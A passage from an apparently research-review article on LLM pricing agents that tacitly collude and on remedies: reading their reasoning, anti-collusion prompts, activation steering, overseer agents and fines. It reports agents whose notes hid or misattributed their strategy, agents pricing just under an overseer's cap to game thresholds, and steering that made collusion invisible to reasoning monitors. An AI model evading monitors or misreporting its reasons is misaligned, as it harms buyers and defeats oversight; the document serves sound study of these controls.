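The traces did contain some information about collusion. The first judge also estimated whether each trace pointed towards a price increase, and this estimate rose from 49.5 per cent for the most competitive agents to 54.4 per cent for the most collusive. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042) but too small to identify individual agents. It suggests that the choice of question matters, since asking whether an agent is "colluding with the other agent" may lead a judge to look for an agreement, which tacit collusion does not involve.

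These results show that an agent's written reasoning can fail to match its behaviour, but they don't show that this usually happens. A shop's agent would not normally have its internal computations altered in this way, and Riemer and colleagues chose the alteration for its effect on profits. The judges were also weaker than those an authority could use. The first was the 7-billion-parameter model that had set the prices, and the largest of the seven had 120 billion parameters. None had a separate record of prices when assessing the reasoning.

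One comparison without alteration suggests the same thing. Riemer and colleagues gave some agents a prompt that hinted at cooperation, then added a warning that the government was monitoring their thoughts. With the warning, the profit index rose from 0.32 to 0.62, but the judge's suspicion stayed at about 36 per cent. This was the most striking of nine comparisons involving such warnings, so chance may explain part of the increase.

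The judge results are compatible with the insertion experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which inserting a sentence into an agent's notes changed its price. The text therefore influences behaviour, but it is not the only influence, because changing the model's internal computations altered its prices with little visible effect on the text. A monitor that reads this text can catch collusion that depends on what the agent writes, but it can miss collusion that comes from elsewhere in the model.

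### Notes, justifications and disclosure flags

A company could also ask an agent to explain itself to an overseer. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had two LLM agents set prices under supervision and compared each agent's private notes, its public justification for its price, and a structured flag for disclosing its own conduct. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini with an overseer that only logged decisions, asked for one revision or vetoed prices. The effects of these types of oversight on prices differed by model.

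The flag was the cleanest of the three channels across the models, but no channel reliably revealed how an agent had understood the rules. Anto and Vazquez distinguish two ways the written record can fail. In "cosmetic compliance", the public justification omits strategic reasoning that appears in the private notes, so an authority could find it by obtaining the notes. In the other case, the notes do not make the strategy clear either, so obtaining them would not be enough.

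They argue that an agent writes each text for its own use, not for an auditor. The notes only have to help the agent choose its next price. A note such as "keep the price at 1.85" would do that without recording whether the agent was trying to avoid retaliation, had found a profitable price by experiment or was following a rule.

The models also treated the overseer's limits differently. DeepSeek-Chat V3 aimed to exceed a price cap, while GPT-5.4 mini took it as a hard limit and priced just below it. Claude Sonnet 4's notes described the limit as something it had discovered about the market. Someone who read only those notes could conclude that competition, rather than the overseer, had brought the price down.

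An authority can compare a flag across thousands of agents without interpreting free text, but the agent still reports it itself. If a flag led to fines or blocked prices, companies would have a reason to choose models and prompts that rarely set it. Anto and Vazquez's comparison does not show whether the flag would remain the cleanest channel under that pressure.

### Checking the text against behaviour

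An authority can check an agent's written reasoning against its behavior. Lee and Park suggest presenting the agent with hypothetical competitor actions to see whether its stated reasoning still holds. If an agent's notes say that it will match any price cut, simulating a cut by its competitor would show whether it does.

Tran and Yu's results show why this check is needed. Most of the prompted agents that wrote about price wars never started one when a rival undercut them. An authority that relied on their text would have wrongly concluded that they were enforcing a cartel. By contrast, when Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the Nash price, it punished cuts as instructed, which made them unprofitable. The wording of a strategy alone therefore does not show whether the agent will follow it.

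An agent that never starts a price war may still keep its price high to avoid one. If two such agents compete, each may avoid undercutting the other even though neither would retaliate. A forced price cut would show that they do not retaliate, but not that the prospect of a price war keeps their prices high. To test that, one could use Fish and colleagues' method of removing the sentences about price wars from an agent's notes, rerunning the same round many times, and checking whether the price falls. A fall would show that the sentences were helping to keep the price high. If the price did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might avoid price wars without any reminder in its notes, as the P1 agents seem to have done.

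## Does telling an agent not to collude work?

A company can add a sentence against collusion to an agent's prompt instead of reading what the agent writes. This is easy and can be done with any model. Three groups of researchers have tested such sentences in the standard market, and the resulting prices ranged from above the monopoly level to barely above cost.

### The instructions and their results

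Riemer and colleagues started from an instruction to maximise long-run profit and added that the agent must "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors to maintain a competitive market". One longer version also warned that fines "could be catastrophic for the long-term stability of the user's business", and another included Wikipedia's account of how cartels work. Other prompts replaced the instruction to avoid collusion with a warning that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both.

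Garra also tested a warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". Keppo and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion but did not say how.

| Study and model | Text added to the prompt | Runs | Average price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B | None | 20 | 1.669 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
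| | Avoid collusion | 20 | 1.900 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| | Avoid collusion, with cartel description | 20 | 2.068 | 1.32 | 0.01 |
| | Avoid collusion and penalties | 20 | 1.957 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| | Behaviour monitored | 20 | 1.619 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| | Thoughts monitored | 20 | 1.716 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| | Behaviour and thoughts monitored | 20 | 1.566 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Riemer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | None | 20 | 1.554 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
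| | Avoid collusion | 20 | 1.474 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 with prompt P1 | None | 7 | 1.730 | 0.57 | – |
| | Regulator is watching | 7 | 1.582 | 0.24 | – |
| Garra, DeepSeek-V3.1 with prompt P2 | None | 7 | 1.398 | −0.17 | – |
| | Regulator is watching | 7 | 1.453 | −0.04 | – |
| Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | None | 5 | 2.312 | 1.86 | – |
| | Avoid collusion | 5 | 1.044 | −0.95 | – |

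Garra reports the price index directly. For the other two studies, it can be calculated from the average price and the standard benchmarks of 1.473 and 1.925. Riemer and colleagues average over all 300 rounds, while Garra uses only the last 50.

### When the instruction raises prices

The small DeepSeek model charged 14 per cent more when its prompt told it not to collude, and each seller's profit fell from 27.36 to 24.44 per round, so buyers and sellers were both worse off. Judging by the margins of error, chance could explain the fall in profit but probably not the rise in price. Anyone who looked only at the profit index, which fell from 0.44 to 0.19, would have thought that the instruction worked.

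Two sellers that both charged 1.900 in every round would earn about 33.7 each, almost the full monopoly profit. These agents earned far less, so their prices must have varied widely between rounds or between sellers. The instruction not to collude made their pricing more erratic without making it competitive. When Riemer and colleagues explicitly told agents to collude, the average price was 1.782, lower than when they told agents not to, although the margins of error overlap.

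Adding the cartel description pushed the average price above the monopoly level. The description lists what a cartel must do, such as monitoring its members and punishing those that cheat, and explains that high prices require a long-term view. A weak model might treat this as advice. Riemer and colleagues instead attribute the higher price to context rot, in which a model performs worse as its prompt grows. They say the extra text made the agent less rational.

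The warnings about government monitoring did less harm but helped little. Telling agents that their behaviour was being monitored lowered the profit index from 0.44 to 0.28, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling them that only their thoughts were being monitored did not lower it. Mentioning both had the clearest effect, lowering the average price by 0.10, though chance could produce a drop nearly that large. When the prompt also told the agents to collude, no warning lowered the average price by more than 0.035.

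### Better results with stronger models

With GPT-5.4, the same instruction brought the average price to 1.474, almost exactly the Nash price, and the profit index to zero. The cartel description and the warning about penalties made no further difference. This contrast between the two models is the best evidence that the instruction's effect depends on the model, because Riemer and colleagues used the same market and wording for both. However, there was less excess profit to remove with GPT-5.4, since its profit index without the instruction was only 0.20.

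This result may look better than it is because each run began with a made-up first round in which both sellers charged within 0.05 of the Nash price. An agent that kept its starting price would therefore also average about 1.473. The instruction may have led GPT-5.4 to compete, or it may only have discouraged the model from raising its price. Starting the agents at 1.90 would separate these explanations and better match the situation of a shop whose agent already charges too much.

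Garra's agents did not receive this starting point. His warning lowered the price index under P1 from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Under P2, whose wording already led to lower prices, the average price rose slightly with the warning, and four runs instead of two ended above the Nash price. Garra emphasises that the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant with the warning. With seven runs per prompt, that is weak evidence that the difference disappeared.

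The improvement under P1 may also be partly luck. Garra ran his original experiment 21 times per prompt, at three currency scales, but compared the warning only with the seven runs at the first scale. All seven ended above the Nash price, compared with nine of the other 14. Garra found no significant effect of currency scale, so the first seven may have been high by chance. Across all 21 runs without a warning, 76 per cent ended above the Nash price, compared with 86 per cent of the runs with the warning.

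After the warning, the agents' written plans contain some language about antitrust compliance, so the warning did affect what they wrote. But P1 plans still emphasised stable, profitable prices and the competitor's commitment to them. Garra also reports that sentences mentioning price wars fell from 1,610 to 503. The first figure appears to cover all 42 runs without a warning, while the second covers 14 runs with it. If so, the average per run fell only slightly, from about 38 to 36.

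### Why the results differ so much

An agent can't follow an instruction to compete unless it can price competently. The small DeepSeek model often failed at simpler requests. When Riemer and colleagues told it to maximise demand, which calls for a low price, it charged 1.839 and sold 35.9 units per round, fewer than the 43.5 it sold when told to maximise profit. In a market without a rival, it captured 72 per cent of the achievable profit when told to maximise profit and 88 per cent when told to maximise demand. A model that mixes up these goals is unlikely to identify what it must do to avoid colluding.

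Even a capable model might not know which price is competitive, because the Nash price depends on the demand formula, which agents never see. The instruction "avoid collusion" includes neither a target price nor a method for finding one. Textbooks often use a simpler market with identical products, where competition drives the price down to cost. An agent that applied this lesson to the standard market, where products differ, would aim for the cost of 1 instead of the Nash price of 1.473.

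A more precise instruction could describe a procedure, such as choosing the price that would earn the most in the current round given the rival's last price. Keppo and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents the goal of immediate profit only. Pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents with 32 billion parameters priced at about the competitive (Nash) level, but pairs of GPT-5-mini agents averaged 1.046, 29 per cent below it. So a goal that should lead to the Nash price does not do so with every model.

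The effect of telling an agent not to collude also depends on the rest of the prompt. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, the warning about an overseer had almost no effect once the chief executive had threatened the agents. Riemer and colleagues' warnings were similarly ineffective when the agents were also instructed to collude. Real prompts are likely to contain sales targets and other business goals, which could weaken an instruction not to collude in the same way.

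The software around the models also differed between studies. Garra's agents carried plans from one round to the next, and those of Keppo and colleagues saved a pricing strategy, but Riemer and colleagues gave their agents no notes. Bichler and colleagues found that such differences changed prices in their simulations. A company would therefore have to test the instruction not to collude in its own system, and measure prices as well as profits.

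### Prices close to cost

The instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's prices too far. Without it, two agents with a long-term goal charged 2.312, which is 57 per cent above the competitive level. With it, they charged 1.044, which was 29 per cent below that level and only 0.044 above cost. Keppo and colleagues call the instruction "remarkably effective", and buyers would pay less. But at 1.044, each seller would earn about 2.2 per round, a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition.

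Prices this low are not a Nash equilibrium. If one seller stayed at 1.044, the other could raise its profit from 2.2 to about 7.8 per round by charging 1.33. An agent that prices this low would fail both the certificate that Riemer and colleagues propose and an audit based on calibrated regret, even though its buyers did not overpay.

The instruction itself may not have caused the overcorrection. GPT-5-mini agents given only a short-term goal, with no mention of collusion, charged almost exactly the same price as those told not to collude. The instruction seems to have stopped the agents from protecting future profits, and GPT-5-mini seems to price near cost when it isn't protecting them. A different model might lower its price only to the Nash price, as GPT-5.4 did in a separate experiment.

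In one of Keppo and colleagues' four comparisons, the price did stop close to the competitive level. Only one of the two agents could see its rival's past prices. They charged 2.087 without the instruction and 1.444 with it, which is 2 per cent below the competitive price. Perhaps the agent that could not see its rival's price cuts did not match them, but this is only a guess, since there were five runs and no further test of the mechanism.

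Buyers might not benefit from very low prices for long. A real shop has to pay rent and wages on top of the cost of each item, and its owner would soon notice that the agent earned almost nothing. The owner's simplest fix would be to delete the sentence about collusion, and the GPT-5-mini agents would then presumably go back to charging 2.31.

### Why a company might not use the instruction

An instruction not to collude also costs the seller money when it works. GPT-5.4 agents earned about 24.6 per round without it and 22.3 with it, a loss of 9 per cent. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies may have no incentive to change their prompts this way, and that an authority may be unable to verify the change. Customers cannot see the prompt, and an employee could remove the instruction in seconds. The company could also keep the instruction and add a line about protecting margins.

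A company might have more reason to tell its agent not to collude if the instruction does not work. Under investigation, a seller using the small DeepSeek model could produce a prompt that forbids intentional and tacit collusion, even though its agent charged 1.900. Riemer and colleagues argue that such prompts hide a company's intentions, because an agent can charge a high price despite an explicit instruction not to collude. A rule requiring the instruction could therefore give companies a defence without lowering prices.

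Garra and Riemer and colleagues both gave the added text to every seller. Their results show what might happen if all sellers complied, but not whether one complying seller would lower prices in a market where its rivals ignored the rule. That case matters if compliance is voluntary, because the sellers that would lose the most from competition have the least reason to add the text.

### Changing the model's internal computations

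Riemer and colleagues obtained their most competitive results for the small DeepSeek model with activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations without changing the prompt. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces, and the small DeepSeek model has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers each. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to one layer's activations while the model writes, which shifts its behaviour in a chosen direction.

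To find the direction, Riemer and colleagues ran ten simulations with the ordinary instruction to maximise profit. They then returned to each round and simulated the next ten rounds ten times, to estimate whether the agents' choices in that round led to more or less collusion. They took the 50 moments that most favoured collusion and the 50 that most favoured competition. For each moment, they averaged the activations over the agent's written reasoning. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages:

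$$v = \bar h_{\text{collusive}} - \bar h_{\text{competitive}}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's original activations and $m$ is the steering strength. A positive $m$ pushes the model towards collusion, and a negative one towards competition.

Steering at layer 18 with a strength of −50 gave an average price of 1.494 and a profit index of 0.01. Weaker steering had a smaller effect, with a price of 1.529 and an index of 0.16 at −15, and a price of 1.506 and an index of 0.05 at −35. The price fell more slowly as the strength increased, so it may have been levelling off near the Nash price. Prices also varied far less between runs than they did with the instruction not to collude, with a margin of error of 0.013 compared with 0.183.

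Steering may succeed where the instruction fails because it does not depend on how the model interprets "collusion". The simulator identifies the competitive moments from the profits that follow them. But steering needs a simulated market, because nobody could check in a real one whether a steering strength of −50 was too weak or too strong. The choice of layer also matters, since the same method applied at layer 26 had no consistent effect on prices.

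### Other markets, models and partial steering

Riemer and colleagues also report how closely prices and profits tracked steering strength across seven settings in markets with three sellers. When all three agents were steered, the correlation was 0.92 for price and 0.91 for the profit index, nearly as high as with two sellers. When two were steered, both correlations were above 0.8. When only one was steered, they fell to about 0.5 and were no longer statistically significant.

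In the two-seller market, steering only one agent still gave correlations of 0.87 for price and 0.93 for profit. But a correlation shows how consistently the price moves, not how far. A price that fell steadily from 1.67 to 1.65 could have the same correlation as one that fell to 1.49. Riemer and colleagues note that steering is less effective when it covers only some agents, but without the prices it is unclear how much a single compliant seller would help its customers.

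The tests at other price scales are less convincing than the paper suggests. With a unit cost of 3.20 instead of 1, prices and profits both followed the steering closely. With a unit cost of 10, profits still did, but the correlation between steering and price was only 0.46 (p = 0.30). The listed Nash prices for these markets are 3.69 and 10.49. If only the currency had changed, they would be about 4.71 and 14.73. The markets may therefore differ in more than their units, so the weaker result at the highest scale is hard to interpret.

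Riemer and colleagues also used the same recorded moments to build a separate vector for each of five Qwen3 models. The results below are for a strength of −50.

| Model | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.575 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.480 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.508 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.569 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.486 | 0.03 |

All five profit indexes are close to zero, but Qwen3-14B still charged about 0.10 more than the Nash price. The results do not include the models' prices without steering, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For the smallest model, neither price nor profit varied reliably with steering strength.

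*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tests a more drastic edit in auctions where the buyers' agents exchange activations instead of text and have instructions to collude. It replaces the colluding agents' activations with those the same agents produce under a neutral prompt. Doing this for every colluding agent reduced low bidding by 47.3 percentage points and fully restored the neutral pattern of bids. A full recovery was almost inevitable, because the edit makes the agents bid as if they had received the neutral prompt. An authority that could identify the colluding agents and replace their prompts would not need to edit their activations.

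### Keeping a steered model competitive

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can steer it, but could also switch the steering off or reverse its sign. Riemer and colleagues reversed the sign to produce the highly collusive agents whose reasoning looked no more suspicious to the judges. Publishing a vector that makes agents compete would therefore also give sellers a tool for collusion that is hard to detect from the text.

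Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that simple steering can make a model less competent and its text less coherent if the steering strength is wrong. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) cautions that steering a model all the time may disturb behaviour that needs no correction. It describes methods that steer only when the model's activations show a particular pattern. For a pricing agent, that pattern would have to reveal collusion reliably, including collusion that the agent's text does not mention.

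Riemer and colleagues consider further training as an alternative. Training changes the model's parameters, so the effect might last longer than that of an instruction or a vector that software adds at every step. It would also need more data and computing power, and could alter unrelated abilities. Whatever the method, they want it to work across deployments, which they have partly shown, and to preserve the agent's pricing skill, for which competitive pricing in the standard market is partial evidence. They also want it to be hard for a company to undo secretly after certification, which they leave as an open problem.

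## Can an overseer agent keep prices competitive?

An overseer agent checks the pricing agent's decisions without changing the agent itself. It can be another language model or a fixed program. Unlike a prompt or a steering vector, it can be kept outside the seller's control, so that the seller cannot quietly switch it off.

### Logging, revision, vetoes and fines

Suppose an agent in the standard market, where the competitive price is 1.473, proposes 1.80. The mildest overseer records the proposal and lets it take effect. A stricter one sends the proposal back once with an objection and accepts the agent's answer, even if it is 1.80 again. An overseer with a veto blocks the price, and the software must then use a substitute, such as the last approved price. An overseer can also let the price stand and fine the seller. A fine can influence the agent's next price only if the agent sees the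 deduction in its profit figures. The overseer decides case by case, whereas the regulator in one of Garra's experiments charges damages by a fixed formula.

When Anto and Vazquez compared logging, a single request for revision and a veto, no method worked best for every model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. The request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, and GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three methods. The ranking of the methods reversed between models, so a company that replaced its model might also have to change its form of oversight.

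Anto and Vazquez estimate that the veto lowered an index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 and that revision lowered it by 0.46. They give these figures alongside the result for GPT-5.4 mini. If the figures describe that model, both methods lowered its prices considerably, and those prices must have started far above the competitive level, because they remained above it.

The differences may reflect how the models responded to the overseer's cap. GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it. If the cap in the standard market were 1.60, two such agents might both charge 1.59, giving a price index of 0.26 and a profit index of 0.40. The overseer would never object, and the cap would give both sellers the same target. DeepSeek-Chat V3 aimed to cut its prices further than the cap required, which is consistent with their falling below the competitive level.

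GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level, so the overseer must have let some supracompetitive prices through. Either the cap was too high or the overseer approved prices it should have blocked. Anto and Vazquez do not specify in their published abstract whether a language model or a fixed rule acted as the regulator. A fixed cap that is too high is easy to lower, but a language model that approves high prices might do so again in ways that are harder to predict.

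### A market where firms choose quantities

The largest reported effect of an overseer comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which used a Cournot market. Firms in such a market choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price, whereas sellers in the standard market choose prices. Cournot markets resemble industries that must plan production long in advance.

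The experiment builds on Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, who had two LLM agents produce two products, A and B. If total output of a product is $Q$, its price is

$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, one firm can make product A for \$40 per unit and product B for \$50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each firm can produce up to 100 units per round in total. The concern is market division, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. This happened in all ten runs reported with these unequal costs.

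The price formula and costs give the following outcomes when both firms behave alike.

| Behaviour | Units of cheaper / dearer product per firm | Price of each product | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Cournot–Nash) | 46.7 / 26.7 | \$63.33 | \$1,444 |
| Most profitable market division | 60 / 0 | \$70.00 | \$1,800 |
| Market division with overproduction | 80 / 5 | \$57.50 | \$1,438 |

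The last row uses a split that Lin and colleagues' agents often settled into. The split is clearly market division, but buyers pay less under it than they would under competition.

### From a violation to a fine

The overseer in *Institutional AI* applies a governance graph, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active", can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", and can earn its way back to "active". The rules are fixed before the first round, and the overseer can make only the moves they list. It records each move in a log that allows additions but no changes, so an auditor can check every fine against the rules.

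The overseer has two parts, the Oracle and the Controller. The Oracle is ordinary code with no language model, and it checks for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The Controller carries out the sanctions.

Suppose each firm produces 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, earning \$1,800. The Oracle detects the specialisation and opens a case. The Controller checks that the rules allow a move from "active" to "warning", and the firm learns from its next prompt that it is under review. The warning carries no fine, but if the firm continues, the Controller fines it 35 per cent of that round's profit, or \$630. The firm keeps \$1,170, less than the \$1,444 it would have earned by competing. Repeated violations raise the rate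 to 75 and then 100 per cent, and a suspended firm must stop producing for a set period, such as five rounds.

To get its fine lowered, the firm has to spread its production across both products. Two rounds of improvement earn it a credit, which lowers the fine by one level. The overseer grants no relief until the Herfindahl index is 0.65 or below, which with two firms means that neither makes more than about 77 per cent of a product.

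Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion per round, $p$ is the probability that the overseer detects and sanctions it, and $S$ is the expected loss from the sanction. In the example, market division gains each firm \$356 per round. A fine of \$630 removes the incentive if it follows at least 57 per cent of the time, and a fine of the full \$1,800 does so at 20 per cent. The agents do not have to care about the rule, as long as they understand that breaking it costs more than it earns.

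### What the governance graph changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. The ungoverned agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. A second group also had an unenforced written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output. The third had the governance graph and received a notice every round with each firm's status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

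The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceed their competitive levels. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean, and concentration is the Herfindahl index.

| Condition | Mean tier | Severe runs | Excess concentration | Excess specialisation | Joint profit per run |
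|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.10 | 50.0% | 49% | 137% | \$79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% | 42% | 125% | \$76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% | 18% | 27% | \$66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier by 1.28 compared with no governance (Cohen's d was also 1.28), and all six pairings improved. The written prohibition had little effect overall, but its effect varied by model, as did that of instructions not to collude in pricing markets. The prohibition lowered the mean tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

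The threat of sanctions did not stop violations. The overseer acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. According to a notice from round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid \$3,028.20 in total and was still at the 100 per cent rate, though it was last fined in round 11.

The comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. All the sample notices in the paper included an instruction to diversify, and those for firms under review or paying penalties also listed the number of further rounds of compliance required. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would show whether the fines mattered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the fine rates and other settings after trying several versions in this market. They collected the reported results in new runs, which guards against choosing settings that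 did well by chance, but they still tested the overseer in the same market they had tuned it for.

### Less market division, but lower prices?

The main results do not include the prices that buyers paid, and the collusion tier is a poor substitute. If each firm produces 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply than its rival and 5 of the other, both fall in the severe tier, although their price of \$57.50 is below the competitive \$63.33. An overseer that tells them to diversify makes each firm produce more units at \$50 that its rival could have made for \$40.

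The profit figures also give little sign of a successful cartel. The paper's "profit excess" of 26.63 for ungoverned firms is so large because it compares profit over a whole run with competitive profit in a single round. The \$79,829 that two ungoverned firms earned equals about 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. The notice from round 25 shows that at least one run lasted that long. If every run lasted at least 25 rounds, ungoverned firms earned at most 11 per cent more than competing firms would have, and they earned less if the runs lasted 28 rounds or more.

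The overseer's target may also have influenced where the firms ended up. An 18 per cent excess corresponds to a Herfindahl index of about 0.63, just below the 0.65 needed for relief and well above the competitive 0.54. GPT-5.4 mini similarly priced just under the cap. The closeness to 0.65 may be a coincidence, because the figure is an average over runs that differed widely. Still, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing, and the agents can learn from the notices which patterns the overseer is looking for.

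### A language model as warden

Riemer and colleagues tested an overseer in the standard pricing market. They prompted the same small DeepSeek model that set the prices to also act as a "warden" that could fine the sellers. The profit index fell from 0.44 (±0.14) to 0.39 (±0.22), and the average price fell from 1.669 to 1.641. Both changes are well within the margins of error. The warden also had only a minor effect with three sellers, and it did not help at all with some system prompts.

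The fines generally took a few per cent of profits. The profit index fell by the equivalent of about 0.56 per round, or 2 per cent of what each seller earned without a warden. If the recorded profits are net of fines, the fines alone could explain the fall, with no change in how the agents competed.

Fines this small could hardly have deterred collusion. Without a warden, each seller earned 27.36 per round, 5.06 more than under competition. A 3 per cent fine would take about 0.82, so colluding would still pay even if the warden imposed it every round. The lowest fine in the governance graph is more than ten times that rate. This difference in fines is the simplest explanation for the gap between the two experiments' results, and repeating the warden experiment with a minimum fine of 35 per cent would test it.

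The warden may also have fined the wrong behaviour. When the same DeepSeek model judged the pricing agents' written reasoning, it did not rate them as more suspicious as they became more collusive. A seller that pays about the same fine at 1.50 as at 1.80 has no reason to lower its price. The Oracle applies the same thresholds every time, so a firm can learn what it has to change. The governance experiment also used more capable agents. A small model that often fails to find the most profitable price may also fail to find the new one when a fine changes which price that is.

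Detection was easier in the two-product market as well. Market division is visible in each firm's output, but two identical sellers that both charge the monopoly price split their customers equally, as they would under competition, so the Herfindahl index is 0.5 in both cases. With only one product each, neither seller can specialise. The Oracle's other two signals would not help much, because competing sellers also charge similar prices and change them together when costs or demand change. The governance graph would need a new detector before anyone could use it on pricing agents.

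Riemer and colleagues note that the markets differ but do not claim this explains the gap. In theory, the effect of oversight should spread more easily from one seller to its rival in a pricing market. If an overseer makes one seller cut its price, the rival's best response is to cut its own price somewhat. In the Cournot market, if an overseer makes one firm produce an extra unit, the rival's best response is to produce half a unit less, which undoes part of the gain for buyers.

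They also argue that supracompetitive profits survived in both experiments. This holds for the warden but apparently not for the governance graph, where the governed firms had \$66,815 left, less than the roughly \$72,200 that two competing firms would together earn in 25 rounds.

### Estimating the competitive price

An overseer of pricing agents has to know roughly what a competitive price is. Outside a simulation, it can only estimate that price, and if its estimate were too high, agents that price just under the cap would charge more. If the overseer in the standard market estimated an item's cost at 1.10 instead of 1, it would set the cap at about 1.56. Two agents that charged the full cap would have a price index of 0.20 without breaking the rule.

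A cap that is too low harms sellers. If a supplier raised the cost of an item from 1 to 1.20, the competitive price would rise to about 1.65. An overseer that still enforced a cap of 1.473 would block that price and reduce the seller's margin per item from about 0.45 to 0.27. The overseer could update the cap whenever costs change, but it would depend on cost figures from the seller, which has a reason to exaggerate them.

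A language model could assess such changes case by case, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents it supervises. If both run on the same model and that model treats 1.80 as a normal price, the overseer will approve it. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different developers can miss the same problem, as the seven judges in Riemer and colleagues' experiment did. A fixed program doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions about normal prices, but the people who set its thresholds can also misjudge the market.

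### Who would run the overseer?

A seller could run its own overseer, which could veto prices without legal powers. But an effective overseer, like an instruction not to collude, would cost the seller money. The seller could choose a loose cap, or a form of oversight that has no effect on its model, and still tell an investigator that it supervises its agent.

Bichler and colleagues call for governance of the whole pricing system and suggest that platform operators could control what agents see. An online marketplace could also host an overseer, since it receives every price before customers do. Whether the marketplace would benefit from lower prices depends on how it makes money. In the standard market, sellers' combined revenue is about 139 per round at the competitive price and about 148 at a price of 1.70. A marketplace that keeps a percentage of sales would therefore earn 6 per cent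 more at the higher price, while one that charges a fixed fee per item would earn more at the competitive price, because customers buy more.

A competition authority has the clearest reason to want lower prices. But to veto prices, it would have to review each one before it took effect, and shops may change thousands of prices a day. Fines suit an outside authority better because they can come later, but the governance graph assumes that the overseer can deduct them from profits within the same round. A real company could contest a fine in court for years, and until that ended, its agent would see no deduction in its profit figures unless the company chose to enter one.

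## Do penalties, new entrants and platform rules lower prices?

A regulator or marketplace can also change the market without changing the pricing agents. It can make high prices less profitable, add a competitor, steer customers towards cheaper sellers, or limit what sellers know about each other's prices.

### Fixed fines and damages

*Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that raises its price while trying not to arouse suspicion. If detected, its members may pay a fixed fine, which doesn't depend on the price they charged, or damages, which grow with the overcharge. The overcharge is the gap between the cartel's price and the competitive price, multiplied by units sold. In the model, damages lower the long-run cartel price, but a fixed fine leaves it at the monopoly level.

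In Harrington's model, a large enough fine can stop a cartel from forming, but it does not restrain the long-run price of one that has formed. This result depends on the assumption that buyers become suspicious when prices change, which leads the cartel to raise its price gradually. Once the price has settled, charging slightly more hardly affects the chance of detection or the expected fine, so the cartel charges the most profitable price.

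In the earlier example, with a cost of 2, a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8, two sellers that both charge 8 earn 3,600 each per round. An expected fine of 300 lowers this to 3,300 but gives them no reason to change the price, since any other price would leave them with less. If each seller instead expects to pay a quarter of its overcharge in damages, this also comes to 300 at a price of 8, but the sellers can now do better by charging 7.33, which leaves each with 3,333. That is still more than the competitive profit of 3,200, so damages of this size reduce the price without ending the cartel.

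Like a fixed fine, a penalty that takes a fixed share of profit does not change which price is most profitable. A firm that keeps 65 per cent of its profit earns the most at the same price as a firm that keeps all of it. The percentage fines in the governance graph avoided this problem because they depended on how firms behaved.

Harrington also found that a stricter benchmark can raise the cartel's price. If a court calculated damages in the example from a competitive price of 4 instead of 6, the cartel's best price would rise from 7.33 to 7.67. The overcharge per unit would be larger, so the cartel would sell fewer units.

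In the model, people meet to agree on a price, and those meetings provide the evidence against them. Pricing agents that collude tacitly hold no meetings. Harrington notes in a later paper that the model also left out whether members would keep to the agreed price, which is the central question in tacit collusion. The result on fixed fines weakens if high prices themselves attract attention, as they would if an authority used software to monitor price levels.

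### A penalty based on past overcharges

Garra adapted this theory into a rule for the standard market. In each round, software reduces the profit that an agent sees:

$$\text{observed profit}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

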